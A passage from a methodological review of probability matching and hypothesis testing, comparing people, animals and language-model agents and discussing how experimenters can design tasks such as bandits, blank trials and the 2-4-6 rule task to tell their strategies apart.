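points per trial. Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, give the general formula. If the likelier side comes up with probability p, matching wins p² + (1 − p)², which is less than p whenever p is between 0.5 and 1. At 70:30, matching costs about 36 points over 300 trials.

Experimenters also use a bandit version, in which each option gives rewards independently and the agent sees only the result of the option it picked. *TextBandit* (2025), a benchmark for language models, includes a version where one option gives a reward 65% of the time and the other 30%. Matching means dividing choices in the ratio 65:30, so the agent picks the better option 68% of the time and wins 0.54 points per trial on average, compared with 0.65 for maximizing.

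The matching law is different from probability matching, despite the similar name. Herrnstein, in *Rational Choice Theory*, describes it as a tendency to settle on the division of choices at which every option still in use yields the same average reward. At 70:30, choosing left yields an average of 0.7 and choosing right yields 0.3, however often the agent chooses each. These averages can never be equal, so an agent that follows the matching law should end up using only one option.

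An average can also look like matching when no individual agent matches. If agents always choose left in 40% of sessions and choose at random in the other 60%, left gets 70% of all choices. The experimenter should therefore calculate the share of left choices for each session, using late trials, when learning is over.

### How people and animals choose

Bitterman's goldfish matched on this task and his monkeys maximized. People often fall in between. Feher da Silva and colleagues gave 300 trials at 70:30 to 84 young adults, who chose the likelier side 77% of the time over the last 100 trials. This is closer to matching than to maximizing, but choosing at that rate would win 0.61 points per trial, slightly more than strict matching.

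The number of options also matters. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* compared people and other primates, and found that people consistently matched only when every option was rewarded equally often, so that matching did not reduce their expected reward. When one option was better, most people given three options ended up maximizing, but many given two still matched, chose at random, or favoured the better option without choosing it every time. The standard task has two options, so it may make people look more prone to matching than they generally are.

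More trials and better feedback also help people maximize. In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy tested whether people really fail to maximize. Koehler and James (2009) report in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* that the participants in this study moved towards maximizing when the experimenters compared their results with those of an optimal strategy, but that most of them maximized only after many hundreds of trials. A 100-trial test would have ended before most participants maximized.

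### Looking for a pattern

A person who matches may believe that the sequence has a pattern. If it did, predicting every trial correctly would mean choosing the right-hand option on 30% of trials, so anyone trying out possible patterns would choose it about that often. Koehler and James list Nir Vulkan, who reviewed the research on matching in 2000, among those who have linked matching to a search for patterns. They also describe a 2008 study by Gaissmaier and Schooler, in which people who matched on a random sequence were more likely to find the pattern in a later sequence that had one.

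Koehler and James tested this explanation by giving some students no sequence in which to look for a pattern. They told students that a computer had drawn 30 green and 10 red marbles at random from a bag, replacing each one. Some students watched the draws one by one, while others learned only the totals. The students then bet on 20 more draws, winning 50 cents for each correct guess. Some guessed draw by draw, while others stated only how many times they would guess each colour. Matching was just as common among students who had seen no sequence and could not put their guesses in order. Of the 102 students in the analysis, 46 matched exactly and 14 maximized.

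Koehler and James concluded that matching is an intuitive mistake. People expect about 15 greens in 20 draws and guess green 15 times, without considering other strategies. When the researchers later described both strategies, 18 of the 46 exact matchers ranked maximizing as the better one. Rubinstein (2002) found something similar when he asked students to guess the colours of five cards in sealed envelopes. Only about 40% guessed the most common colour for all five, and about 30% spread their guesses roughly in proportion to how common each colour was.

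Feher da Silva and colleagues object that most of the evidence for this intuition comes from tasks without feedback on each trial. With feedback, choices may depend more on past rewards. They fitted a learning model to their participants' choices and estimated that 85% had searched for patterns, typically assuming that each outcome depended on the previous one or two. Yet this search lowered performance by only about 6%. Searching for patterns may therefore be common but not the main cause of matching.

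An experimenter can test whether an agent searches for patterns by planting one in the sequence of outcomes. One pattern used with people repeats every 12 trials: left, left, right, left, right, left, left, left, right, right, left, left. Left comes up two thirds of the time, and the last five outcomes always predict the next. An agent that learns the pattern wins every trial, a maximizer wins 67% of trials, and an agent that matches without regard to order wins about 56%. A control sequence should keep the same odds but put the outcomes in random order. If an agent matches on the control and wins nearly every trial on the pattern, it is at least sensitive to order.

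The planted pattern has to change which choice is best on some trials. Suppose right never comes up twice in a row but still comes up on 30% of trials overall. The chance of right after a left is then 43%, so left is always the better prediction, and an agent that knows the pattern can do no better than one that always predicts left.

### Exploring in case the odds change

An agent might occasionally choose the worse option to check whether it has improved. This makes sense in a bandit task, where an agent learns about an option only by choosing it. The simplest test is to show the outcomes of both options after every choice. An agent that was choosing the worse option to gather information should then stop, because exploring no longer tells it anything extra. The experimenter can also state that the odds will never change. If this statement makes the agent maximize but showing both outcomes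 doesn't, the agent may have been expecting the odds to change without needing to explore to detect it.

Feher da Silva and colleagues estimated that exploration, which in their model means choosing at random some of the time, lowered performance in the ball task by 19%, more than any other cause they considered. They put the effect of recency, a tendency to give less weight to older outcomes, at 13%. Exploring could not help participants, because seeing where the ball landed told them what either prediction would have earned. The 19% would also include random choices caused by lapses of attention or boredom, so it is not evidence that people were looking for information.

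### Following the last outcome

Win-stay, lose-shift produces matching without any estimate of the odds. In the ball task, an agent that repeats a correct prediction and changes a wrong one always predicts the side where the ball last appeared. The ball appears on the left 70% of the time, so the agent predicts left 70% of the time.

The win-stay, lose-shift rule shows clearly in the order of choices. An agent that follows it strictly has win-stay and lose-shift rates of 1. An agent that chooses at random, with a 70% chance of left each time, has a win-stay rate of about 0.64 and a lose-shift rate of 0.5. In the data of Feher da Silva and colleagues, 65% of predictions repeated the previous outcome. This is weak evidence for the rule, because someone who predicted left on a random 77% of trials would repeat the previous outcome 61% of the time anyway.

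In a bandit task, the experimenter can also distinguish win-stay, lose-shift from matching by changing the odds. Suppose option A pays 90% of the time and option B pays 60%. A matcher chooses each option in proportion to how often it pays, so it picks A on 60% of trials (90 out of 150). An agent that follows win-stay, lose-shift leaves A after 10% of choices and B after 40%, so it spends four times as long on A and picks it on 80% of trials. With the 65% and 30% used in *TextBandit*, matching would predict 68% and win-stay, lose-shift 67%, which are too close to tell the two apart.

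### Learning too little, or learning the wrong thing

Matching may be a stage on the way to maximizing. If an agent chooses left on 70% of trials after 300 trials and on 95% after 1,500, it was still learning when it appeared to match. Longer sessions would reveal this, provided that a language model can still use the history in its longer prompt.

Some learning rules never get past matching, however long the training. Szlak, Aberg and Paz (2021), in *Suboptimal and trait-like reinforcement learning strategies correlate with midbrain encoding*, analyse a rule that adjusts the probability q of choosing left. With a learning rate α, an outcome in favour of left raises q by α(1 − q), and an outcome in favour of right lowers it by αq. At 70:30, the average change is

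0.7α(1 − q) − 0.3αq = α(0.7 − q),

which is zero when q = 0.7. The agent therefore ends up matching on average. Win-stay, lose-shift is the extreme case, with α = 1.

Now suppose the agent learns only from its wins. The chance that it picks left and wins is 0.7q, and the chance that it picks right and wins is 0.3(1 − q), so the average change is

0.7q × α(1 − q) − 0.3(1 − q) × αq = 0.4αq(1 − q).

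This is positive until q reaches 1, so the agent moves towards maximizing. Ignoring losses therefore earns more in this task than learning from them. With a high learning rate, however, the agent can settle on the worse option. If α is 1 and the agent starts with no preference, its first win fixes its choice for the rest of the session, and that win comes from the worse option 30% of the time. Across many sessions, the agent would choose left 70% of the time, as in matching, even though it never switches after its first win in a session.

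Szlak and colleagues fitted a mixture of these two rules to people's choices in nine versions of a two-option task. The participants ranged from matchers to maximizers, and individuals were fairly consistent across versions. But each version had only 50 trials, so the study can't show what they would have done after several hundred.

Telling participants the odds removes the need to learn them. In *Explaining Human Choices with Simple Vector Representations*, DiBerardino and Anderson (2025) had people look for a simulated child in a house and showed them the chance of finding the child in each room. Participants' choices still fell between matching and maximizing, which ignorance of the odds cannot explain. If an AI agent maximizes when it knows the odds but matches when it has to learn them, the problem is more likely to be in how it learns.

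### Matching without a choice strategy

Neural networks can match for a reason that has nothing to do with choosing. Kharratzadeh and Shultz (2015), in *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, prove that if a network learns to predict yes-or-no outcomes with the smallest possible squared error, its output approaches their probabilities. Suppose that the ball appears on the left in 70 of 100 trials, which the network codes as 1, and on the right in 30, which it codes as 0. If the network gives the same output o every time, its total squared error is

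70(1 − o)² + 30o²,

which is smallest when o = 0.7. Language models learn to predict text with a different measure of error, based on logarithms, but it has its minimum at the same place.

A network that has learned this task perfectly therefore assigns "left" a probability of 0.7. If the software draws the agent's answer at random from the network's probabilities, the answer is "left" 70% of the time. The agent is matching, but the network is only predicting the next outcome, and the sampling turns that prediction into a choice.

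The sampling temperature then determines how the agent appears to behave. The formula given earlier, which at a temperature of 0.5 works out as 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), yields these results for the same network:

| Temperature | Share of "left" | Points per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Reading the probabilities of a one-word answer directly avoids this problem. It also reveals differences that a temperature of zero would hide, since a network that gives "left" a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 would both always answer "left". If the experimenter has to vary the temperature instead, each run should start from the same recorded history, because a different choice early in a session would change the history behind every later choice. If the model reasons in writing first, the probability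 of its final word depends on that reasoning, so the experimenter has to generate the whole response many times and count the answers.

Neither method shows why the network assigned 0.7 to "left". It might be predicting the outcome, or training might have taught it to match. Changing the rewards could help. If a correct "right" earns five points and a correct "left" earns one, always choosing right earns 1.5 points per trial on average, and always choosing left earns 0.7. A network that only predicts where the ball will appear would still give "left" 0.7, while an agent that chooses for reward should switch to right. Adding a pattern to the sequence would not distinguish the two, because a good predictor would learn the pattern too.

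### Language models that learn from outcomes

Few published experiments seem to give current language models the classic task, with fixed odds and sessions long enough to distinguish matching from slow learning. The closest is the two-planet experiment by Wang, Ward and Zhang, in which the models nearly maximized when the odds were 75:25. But the better planet was always the one they tended to try first, so an agent that stuck with its first choice would have scored just as well. Swapping the planets in half the sessions would show whether the models had learned which one was better.

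*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) had language models make repeated choices with feedback for 100 rounds. In most cases, how often they chose the better option did not change significantly during the session. A simple rule based on recent outcomes agreed with 78% to 91% of the models' choices, a much stronger recency effect than in people. An agent that relied entirely on the last outcome would match in the ball task, so any matching in these models is more likely to come from recency than from knowledge of the odds. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

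*TextBandit* could help fill the gap. The model gets written feedback on whether it has earned a token but is never given the odds, so it has to learn them from its own results. To test for matching, an experimenter would need to record how often the model chooses each option as well as its total reward.

### Producing a mix on request

Probability learning is a different test from asking a model to give a certain answer 70% of the time. In probability learning, the agent has to discover the odds and earn as much as it can, and the best policy involves no randomness. When asked for a mix, the agent is told the proportions and succeeds only if its answers are suitably random. Always choosing the more likely option can therefore be perfect in probability learning but fail the other test.

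*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, November 2025) asked eight language models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, using a separate call for each answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" 2% of the time when asked for 45%. All eight models almost always gave whichever answer was supposed to be more likely, so the share of ones jumped suddenly at a requested probability of 50%. Raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the maximum, made almost no difference.

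The researchers also asked for ten answers in one call. The average came closer to the requested probability, but the counts varied too little between sets. With a 15% chance of a "1", independent draws would produce exactly one "1" in about 35% of sets of ten. Most of the models produced exactly one much more often than that. They seemed to adjust later answers to make up for earlier ones.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) found the same failure in newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It tested six models on nine requested probabilities from 1% to 99%. With written reasoning, their average error was 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points. A model that mixed perfectly at 50% but otherwise always gave the more likely answer would have an average error of 15.4 points, so most of the error came from always choosing the more likely answer.

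Changing the temperature did not solve the problem here either. When it answered immediately, Google's Gemma 4 chose the likelier option in all 23,040 trials with unequal odds, at every temperature that Foster kept. This could happen if the network gives almost all the probability to one answer. If a word has a probability of 99.99%, a temperature of 2 still leaves it at 99%. Such extreme probabilities also limit the confound from sampling. A network trained only to predict outcomes would be expected to match at a temperature of 1, but further training can make a commercial model's probabilities much more extreme.

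Seeing their previous choices made some models adjust later ones to match the requested proportion. When Foster asked Gemma 4 to choose one option a third of the time, it did so exactly three times in 44 of 48 ten-choice sequences, compared with about 12 expected from independent draws. Experimenters should check for this in probability learning too. If an agent chooses left at random 70% of the time, the number of lefts in a block of ten varies with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If every block contains exactly seven, the agent is probably balancing its earlier choices.

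Giving the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 reduced the average error to between 0.9 and 3.0 points. The models could therefore turn a stated probability into a choice when they had a source of randomness, but this does not show whether they can learn probabilities from outcomes.

### When matching is the better policy

Competition can make matching rational. Suppose a prize is on the left with a 70% chance and on the right with a 30% chance. Each of 100 searchers picks a side, and those on the side with the prize split it equally. If all of them go left, each expects 0.7/100 of the prize, but one who switched to the right would have a 30% chance of getting all of it. If 70 go left and 30 go right, each expects 0.01 of the prize (0.7/70 or 0.3/30), so nobody gains by switching. Alpern and Broom (2026), in *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)*, prove a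 more general version, in which searchers decide how often to trust a signal that is sometimes wrong. The equilibrium with many searchers is to trust the signal exactly as often as it is right, though searchers should trust it more often when there are few of them.

Competition does not always favour matching, though. In the game that Foster used, one player tries to make the same choice as an opponent who tries to differ. In equilibrium, the first player should choose each option half the time, even if a win on one of them is worth much more, because an uneven mix would be easier to exploit. All six models, reasoning without a random-number tool, chose the option with the larger prize at least 95% of the time when that prize was eight times the smallest. People in an earlier experiment had done much the same. With the tool available, four of the six still used it too little or too badly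 to prevent an opponent from profiting.

If the odds may change, picking the worse option now and then can reveal that it has improved. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, show that an agent will match if it tries to make its future observations fit a desired distribution instead of maximizing reward. They suggest that the extra exploration may help in changing environments. But at 70:30, matching loses an average of 0.12 points per trial, compared with 0.04 for trying the worse option on one trial in ten. The extra loss is worthwhile only if the odds change often enough and the agent cannot see what the other option would have earned. Before counting matching as a mistake, an experimenter should therefore tell the agent that the odds are fixed, show it both outcomes and make sure that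 it has no competitors.

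## Finding out which hypothesis an agent is testing

An experimenter can learn little about the rule behind an agent's choices from how often it picks each option. An agent that picks the left-hand object half the time could be guessing, alternating between sides, or always choosing a black object that keeps changing sides. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to arrange the objects so that each rule leads to a different sequence of choices.

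### Systematic errors in rats and monkeys

Rats that are learning which alley leads to food often keep to one side for a while before they solve the problem. Krechevsky (1933) called such regularities "hypotheses" and studied them in a maze that had no solution. Two groups of rats ran the maze for 14 days. Each of the eight habits a rat could adopt led into an open alley half the time and a dead end the other half, so differences in reward could not explain why a rat preferred one.

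Random choices rarely match such a habit in a short test. Ten choices between two alleys can form 1,024 sequences, so if each of eight habits gives a different sequence, a random chooser matches one of them perfectly less than 1% of the time. A chance match becomes much more likely if the experimenter searches two weeks of choices for any run that looks systematic, so the experimenter should fix the list of habits and the length of the run in advance.

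Spence objected in 1940 that a habit such as always turning left is not adaptive and would slow learning, so "hypothesis" was the wrong word for it (recounted in Kenoyer, 1970, *Some Hypothesis Theory Models for Performance in Concept Learning Tasks*). The habit also falls short of the definition used here. A rule governs the rat's choices, but whichever rule a rat followed in Krechevsky's maze, half of the outcomes went against it, and a rat that kept following the rule anyway was not treating failure as refutation.

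Harlow's monkeys came closer. They got better at choosing between new pairs of objects, which Harlow called the formation of a learning set. Medin (1972) reports in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* that their accuracy on the second trial of each problem rose from 52% in the first eight of 344 problems to over 90% in the last 112, a slower improvement than Zentall's review describes.

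Harlow also found that the monkeys' errors were systematic. For example, a monkey that had got food by choosing the object on the left might choose the wrong object when the correct one first moved to the right, presumably because it had not yet learned whether the object or the side mattered. Harlow measured this effect by comparing errors on trials when the correct object first moved with errors on similar trials when it had not yet moved.

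Quick success on new problems does not reveal which rule an animal is following, if it is following one. If the monkeys had learned win-stay, lose-shift as an abstract rule, practice with repeated reversals of one pair of objects should have prepared them for new pairs, because the same rule solves both tasks. Medin reports that this practice helped chimpanzees immediately, but helped monkeys much less. He proposed that monkeys learn to expect food from objects in general, and so stop attending to left and right. A small difference in expected reward between the two objects is then enough to decide the choice. A computer simulation of this process improved as monkeys do and made similar errors, without using any abstract rule.

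### Levine's blank trials

In the 1960s, Levine found a way to identify a person's hypothesis from a few choices. Two objects appear side by side on each trial, and one is correct. They differ in colour, letter, size and position, each of which has two values. If a single value always decides the answer, there are eight possible rules: black, white, X, T, large, small, left and right. After a trial with feedback, the person makes several choices without learning whether they are right. These blank trials provide no new evidence, so the person has no reason to change hypothesis partway through.

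The objects have to appear in suitable combinations, such as these:

| Blank trial | Left-hand object | Right-hand object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | large black X | small white T |
| 2 | small black T | large white X |
| 3 | small white X | large black T |
| 4 | large white T | small black X |

Someone whose hypothesis is "black" chooses left, left, right, right (LLRR). The other hypotheses give RRLL for white, LRLR for X, RLRL for T, LRRL for large, RLLR for small, LLLL for left and RRRR for right. Four left-or-right choices can form 2⁴ = 16 patterns, eight of which fit a hypothesis. The other eight, such as LLLR, contain one or three left choices and fit none.

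A random responder's answers therefore fit a hypothesis half the time. If a share g of the sets comes from guessing and the rest come from people who follow one hypothesis without mistakes, the share of sets that fit a hypothesis is 1 − g/2.

Halff (1971), in *The Differential Effects of Stimulus Presentation During Error- and Success-Feedback Intervals*, summarizes Levine's results from a harder version with eight features. About 91% of the sets fitted one hypothesis, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If guessing caused all the misfits, people guessed in about 18% of sets. Occasional slips could also cause misfits. In the four-trial design above, someone who follows one hypothesis but slips on 2.5% of choices produces a set that fits no hypothesis about 9% of the time.

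The hypotheses that Levine inferred also correctly predicted people's choices on about 95% of the following feedback trials. People kept their hypothesis about 94% of the time after hearing that they were right, and dropped it about 99% of the time after hearing that they were wrong. This is good evidence for two parts of the definition of hypothesis testing, since people followed a rule on new combinations of features and dropped it when an outcome contradicted it.

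Halff repeated the procedure with 40 students, who each solved 16 problems with eight features. Eight features give 16 hypotheses, so with four blank trials all 16 possible patterns would have fitted a hypothesis. Halff added a fifth, so that 16 of the 32 possible patterns fitted none. Between 94% and 96% of the students' patterns fitted a hypothesis, depending on the group.

Blank trials can also show how well people choose a new hypothesis after an error. Some of Halff's students saw the correct object again when they made a mistake. Their next hypothesis agreed with that trial about 98% of the time, compared with 87% to 89% for the other students, and it was the right one after about 30% of errors instead of 21%. Some poor hypotheses therefore came from forgetting the evidence. A language model with the whole history in its prompt should not have this problem, so if it keeps adopting hypotheses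 that earlier trials ruled out, it is probably failing to use evidence it still has.

The students were consistent partly because of how Halff set up the experiment. He told them that mixing solutions within a set of blank trials would cause at least one error, and paid them eight cents for each set without errors. They had also learned the full list of features and solved 12 practice problems. The results show that people can stick to one hypothesis at a time, but not that they usually do.

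### Running blank trials on an AI agent

An experimenter can give a language model the same objects as written descriptions. The instructions should state that some trials give no feedback whatever the agent chooses, because the agent might otherwise treat the lack of feedback as failure. On such trials, Halff's screen showed the word "BLANK". Both blank trials and trials with feedback should count towards the agent's final score. Kenoyer describes an experiment by Chumbley in which some people made no choices during training and then answered every test question correctly. Chumbley's instructions had apparently led them to care only about the test, so their behaviour during training did not show what they had learned.

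Extra blank trials are easy to run with AI agents and make the test much stricter. Eight choices can form 256 patterns, and only eight of those fit a hypothesis, so a random responder looks consistent about 3% of the time, compared with 50% for four trials. The second four trials should present the objects in a different order to distinguish an agent that follows the X from one that merely alternates between left and right, since both produce LRLR in the table above.

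The experimenter can also save the session after a feedback trial and run each blank trial in a separate copy. The blank choices then cannot influence one another, and the prompt stays the same length. However, an agent that settles on a hypothesis only in its written reasoning may settle on a different one in each copy. If it follows black in the first two copies and X in the other two, the combined pattern is LLLR, which fits no hypothesis, even though a hypothesis guided every choice. The experimenter should therefore run blank trials both in copies and in sequence. If the patterns fit a hypothesis only when the trials run in sequence, the agent probably stays consistent because it can see its earlier answers or reasoning.

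Blank trials before any feedback show which hypotheses an agent starts with. In a 1963 study, Levine made colour the relevant feature in 12 problems and letter in the next 12, and inserted sets of blank trials among them as test problems. People tried colour increasingly often during the first 12 problems. Soon after the change, colour fell sharply and letter rose to about half of all hypotheses. People evidently carried hypotheses over from one problem to the next. With a language model, this check can reveal an initial preference that would otherwise look like learning from feedback.

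In 1968, Kenoyer and Phillips used a different method, without blank trials. In one condition, they told people that their first three answers were right, whatever they had chosen. Any three choices fitted exactly one of the eight hypotheses, which then became the correct rule for the rest of the problem. People got 97.6% of the remaining answers right. This shows that they learned from the first three trials, but Kenoyer cautions that it does not show what guided those first choices. Someone who guessed three times and remembered everything could have worked out the rule afterwards, as could a model with a complete history in its prompt.

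All of these methods depend on a short list of possible rules. Schlag-Rey and Suppes, in *Higher order dimensions in concept identification*, criticized blank-trial experiments as limited in scope for this reason. Suppose an agent chooses whichever object has at least two of the values black, X and large. On the four trials above it answers LRRR, which fits no single-feature hypothesis, so the experimenter would mistake it for a guesser. Repeating the four trials can reveal the mistake, because the agent would give LRRR again, whereas a random responder repeats its previous pattern only one time in 16.

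### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Blank trials show which hypothesis an agent applies to questions the experimenter chose. To test whether a hypothesis guides the agent's search for evidence, the experimenter has to let the agent choose the questions.

In the best-known task of this kind, from 1960, Wason told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He answered yes or no to each set. Participants could announce a rule at any time and continue after a wrong announcement for up to 45 minutes. The rule was any three numbers in rising order, but 2-4-6 suggests something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two. A participant with that idea might try 8-10-12, then 20-22-24, and get a yes each time without learning that the idea was wrong.

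*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of Wason's 29 participants gave the correct rule in their first announcement and 21 found it eventually. A negative test is a query that should get a no if the current hypothesis is right. The six averaged 1.79 negative tests for every positive one, while the other 23 averaged 0.24 before their first announcement. Wason identified negative tests from the reasons participants wrote down for each proposal.

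Klayman and Ha showed in 1987 that whether a positive test can refute a hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. Psychologists had therefore oversimplified when they took the preference for positive tests as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for support for an idea instead of trying to refute it. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) set out the possible relations between a hypothesis and the true rule in *FALSIFYBENCH*, and the following table illustrates them with number rules.

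| Hypothesis | True rule | Relation | Tests that can refute the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| even numbers rising by two | rising numbers | hypothesis too narrow | negative only |
| rising numbers | even numbers rising by two | hypothesis too broad | positive only |
| even numbers | rising numbers | partial overlap | positive or negative |
| falling numbers | rising numbers | no overlap | positive or negative |
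| rising numbers | rising numbers | identical | none |

In the second row, the participant tests the hypothesis "rising numbers" with 1-5-9, expects a yes and gets a no. This positive test refutes the hypothesis. No negative test could, because any triple that doesn't rise also breaks the true rule. Wason's task is an example of the first row, where positive tests always get a yes. Even there, a negative test may fail to refute the hypothesis. For example, someone who thinks the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and tries 6-4-2 expects a no and gets one.

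A person or an agent cannot know in advance which row applies, so positive testing is not irrational in itself. A count of positive tests measures poor strategy only when the experimenter has designed the task so that hypotheses will be too narrow.

### Language models with a hidden number rule

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted Wason's task for language models. Each episode began with three numbers that fitted four different rules, one of which was the hidden rule. For example, 97-67-37 fits "all prime numbers", "contains a prime", "all positive" and "never increasing". The model then alternated between guessing the rule and testing three numbers of its choice, with 45 turns of each. After each test, it received a yes or no on whether the numbers fitted the hidden rule, but it got no feedback on its guesses. Each model played 80 episodes under each prompt, and an episode counted as a success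 if any guess was right.

The study reports results for eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice, once with thinking mode off and once with it on. In thinking mode, a model writes out reasoning before it answers. With a basic prompt, success ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven made more positive tests than negative ones.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two prompts that had helped people. One asked the model to pick a feature of the last example and test numbers with the opposite feature. The other called triples that fitted the rule DAX and those that did not MED, and asked the model to find a rule for each. They report that such prompts raised the average rate of rule discovery from 42% to 56%. These figures match the average for the six runs in thinking mode, with the two prompts combined. Across all eleven runs,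 the prompt about opposites raised success from about 32% to 41%. Without thinking mode, the prompt with two names lowered average success from 19% to 13%.

The prompt about opposites also included an instruction to test triples that "both confirm and contradict your current idea". As with the instructions to GPT-5.5 in the tool task, the improvement is better evidence of what some models can do when instructed than of how they search by default.

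Results from the three Qwen3 models show that negative testing cannot explain all the differences in success. These models are the best comparison in the study because the same network was tested with and without thinking.

| Model | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | Negative tests per positive test, without thinking | Negative tests per positive test, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
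| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Thinking made all three models more successful, although they ran far fewer negative tests. They may have drawn better conclusions from each answer, or thought of better hypotheses. Positive tests may also have been the right choice in some episodes. If a model guesses "contains a prime" when the rule is "all prime numbers", its hypothesis is too broad, and only a positive test can refute it.

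Across models and prompts, a higher ratio of negative to positive tests was correlated with finding more rules. Part of this correlation could come from how the study calculates the ratio. It adds up the tests from all episodes, counting each episode only until the first correct guess, so presumably all 45 tests count in a failed episode. Suppose that two models make negative tests half the time during their first ten turns and a tenth of the time after that, and that they solve each problem on turn ten or not at all. If one model solves 80% of its problems and the other solves 20%, their ratios are 0.50 and 0.26, although both search in the same way. Comparing only the first few turns of every episode would avoid this problem. The problem does not explain the effect of thinking, because it would have raised the ratio as success increased.

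### Animals, vertebrates and words that begin with "a"

*FALSIFYBENCH* replaces numbers with categories of things, partly because the 2-4-6 task is probably in language models' training data. In one game, the model sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", and has to discover that the rule is "animals". The opening items come from a narrower category, in this case vertebrates, so the first hypothesis is likely to be too narrow. The model has up to 20 turns, and on each it either tests three new items or guesses the rule. With each test, it has to state its current hypothesis and explain its choice.

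Bertolazzi and colleagues ran 12 models on 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat found the most rules, 75%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, found 41%. Reasoning did not always help, since GPT-5-Nano used it and found only 12%. Models released since GPT-5.2-Chat may score higher.

The more successful models tended to make a smaller share of positive tests (correlation −0.78). Positive tests made up 27.3% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for models without extended reasoning. In a second analysis, which compared individual games and allowed for general differences between models, a game with 75% positive tests had about one-eighth the odds of success of a game with 25%.

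This is stronger evidence for the value of negative tests than the correlation in the number task, but it comes from games designed to reward them. Bertolazzi and colleagues checked the design by having GPT-5-Mini compare each stated hypothesis with the true rule. For almost every model, the hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of the turns. They also calculated how often a test refuted the model's hypothesis. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest rate, at 59.2%, but GPT-5.2-Chat won more games with a rate of 49.5%. To win, a model also has to replace a refuted hypothesis with a good one.

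In failed games, models often replaced their hypotheses with poor ones. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed at least one rule about spelling, such as all the items starting with "a". Some hypotheses in failed games did not overlap with the true rule at all, so they could not fit the opening items, which fit the true rule. Unless GPT-5-Mini misjudged these hypotheses, the model had either misunderstood an item or disregarded evidence still in its prompt.

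Each model also answered the yes-or-no questions in its own games, through separate calls. This could have misled the weaker models, but a human annotator agreed with 85% to 95% of the sampled answers from most of them, and wrong answers in the sample had no clear effect on success.

### Blickets and causes

In the blicket test, which comes from research on children, a child places objects on a machine to find out which ones are "blickets", the objects that can switch it on. GX-Chen and colleagues used a text version in 2025 to study biases in how language agents reason about causes. Jhaveri and colleagues adapted that version to see whether their own results held for tasks that don't involve number rules.

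Their test had four or eight objects, of which two or three were blickets. The machine followed one of three rules. Under OR, it switched on when at least one blicket was on it, and under AND, only when all of them were. Under XOR, one blicket could switch the machine on, and adding a second switched it off again. The agent alternated between tests and guesses as before, and succeeded if it named both the blickets and the rule. There were 192 episodes for each model and prompt.

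The prompt about opposites raised average success from 52% to 62% in the five thinking models that took this test. Qwen3-32B improved most, from 57% to 86%. Without thinking, however, the same model's success fell from 64% to 56% under this prompt, even though it made more tests that contradicted its stated hypothesis (1.33 negative tests for every positive one, up from 1.00). Qwen3-14B without thinking showed the same pattern.

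Training can also change how an agent searches. Jhaveri and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B the number task with the prompt about opposites, then trained each model on the tests it had made. Without the prompt, both models did better on the blicket task than they had before training, though not as well as the untrained models did with the prompt. This suggests that the training taught a way of testing that was not specific to numbers.

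### Scoring the query instead of the stated guess

Both studies classify a test as positive or negative by comparing it with the hypothesis the model has just stated. That hypothesis is a self-report and may not be the rule that produced the test. Suppose a model states the rule "even numbers rising by two" and then tries 3-7-12. This would count as a negative test. But if the model was working with "rising numbers", the test fit that rule and was positive. A prompt that makes a model state narrower rules could therefore make its testing look more critical without changing its queries. Jhaveri and colleagues report that the stated rules generally reflected the model's current hypothesis, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

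Expected information gain offers a score that needs no announcement. It measures how much a query should reduce uncertainty about the rule, averaged over the possible answers. If feedback is always correct and each answer is yes or no, the gain in bits is

EIG = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the total probability of the rules under which the answer would be yes. (A term with a probability of zero counts as zero.) The gain is greatest, at 1 bit, when yes and no are equally likely, and zero when the answer is certain.

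Suppose the opening example is 2-4-6 and three rules are equally likely.

| Query | Even numbers rising by two | Any numbers rising by two | Any rising numbers | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | yes | yes | yes | 0 bits |
| 1-3-5 | no | yes | yes | 0.92 bits |
| 1-2-3 | no | no | yes | 0.92 bits |
| 6-4-2 | no | no | no | 0 bits |

For 1-3-5, two of the three rules give a yes, so p is 2/3 and the gain is 0.92 bits. The table also shows that counting negative tests can mislead, because 6-4-2 is a negative test of every rule on the list, but the agent learns no more from it than from 8-10-12.

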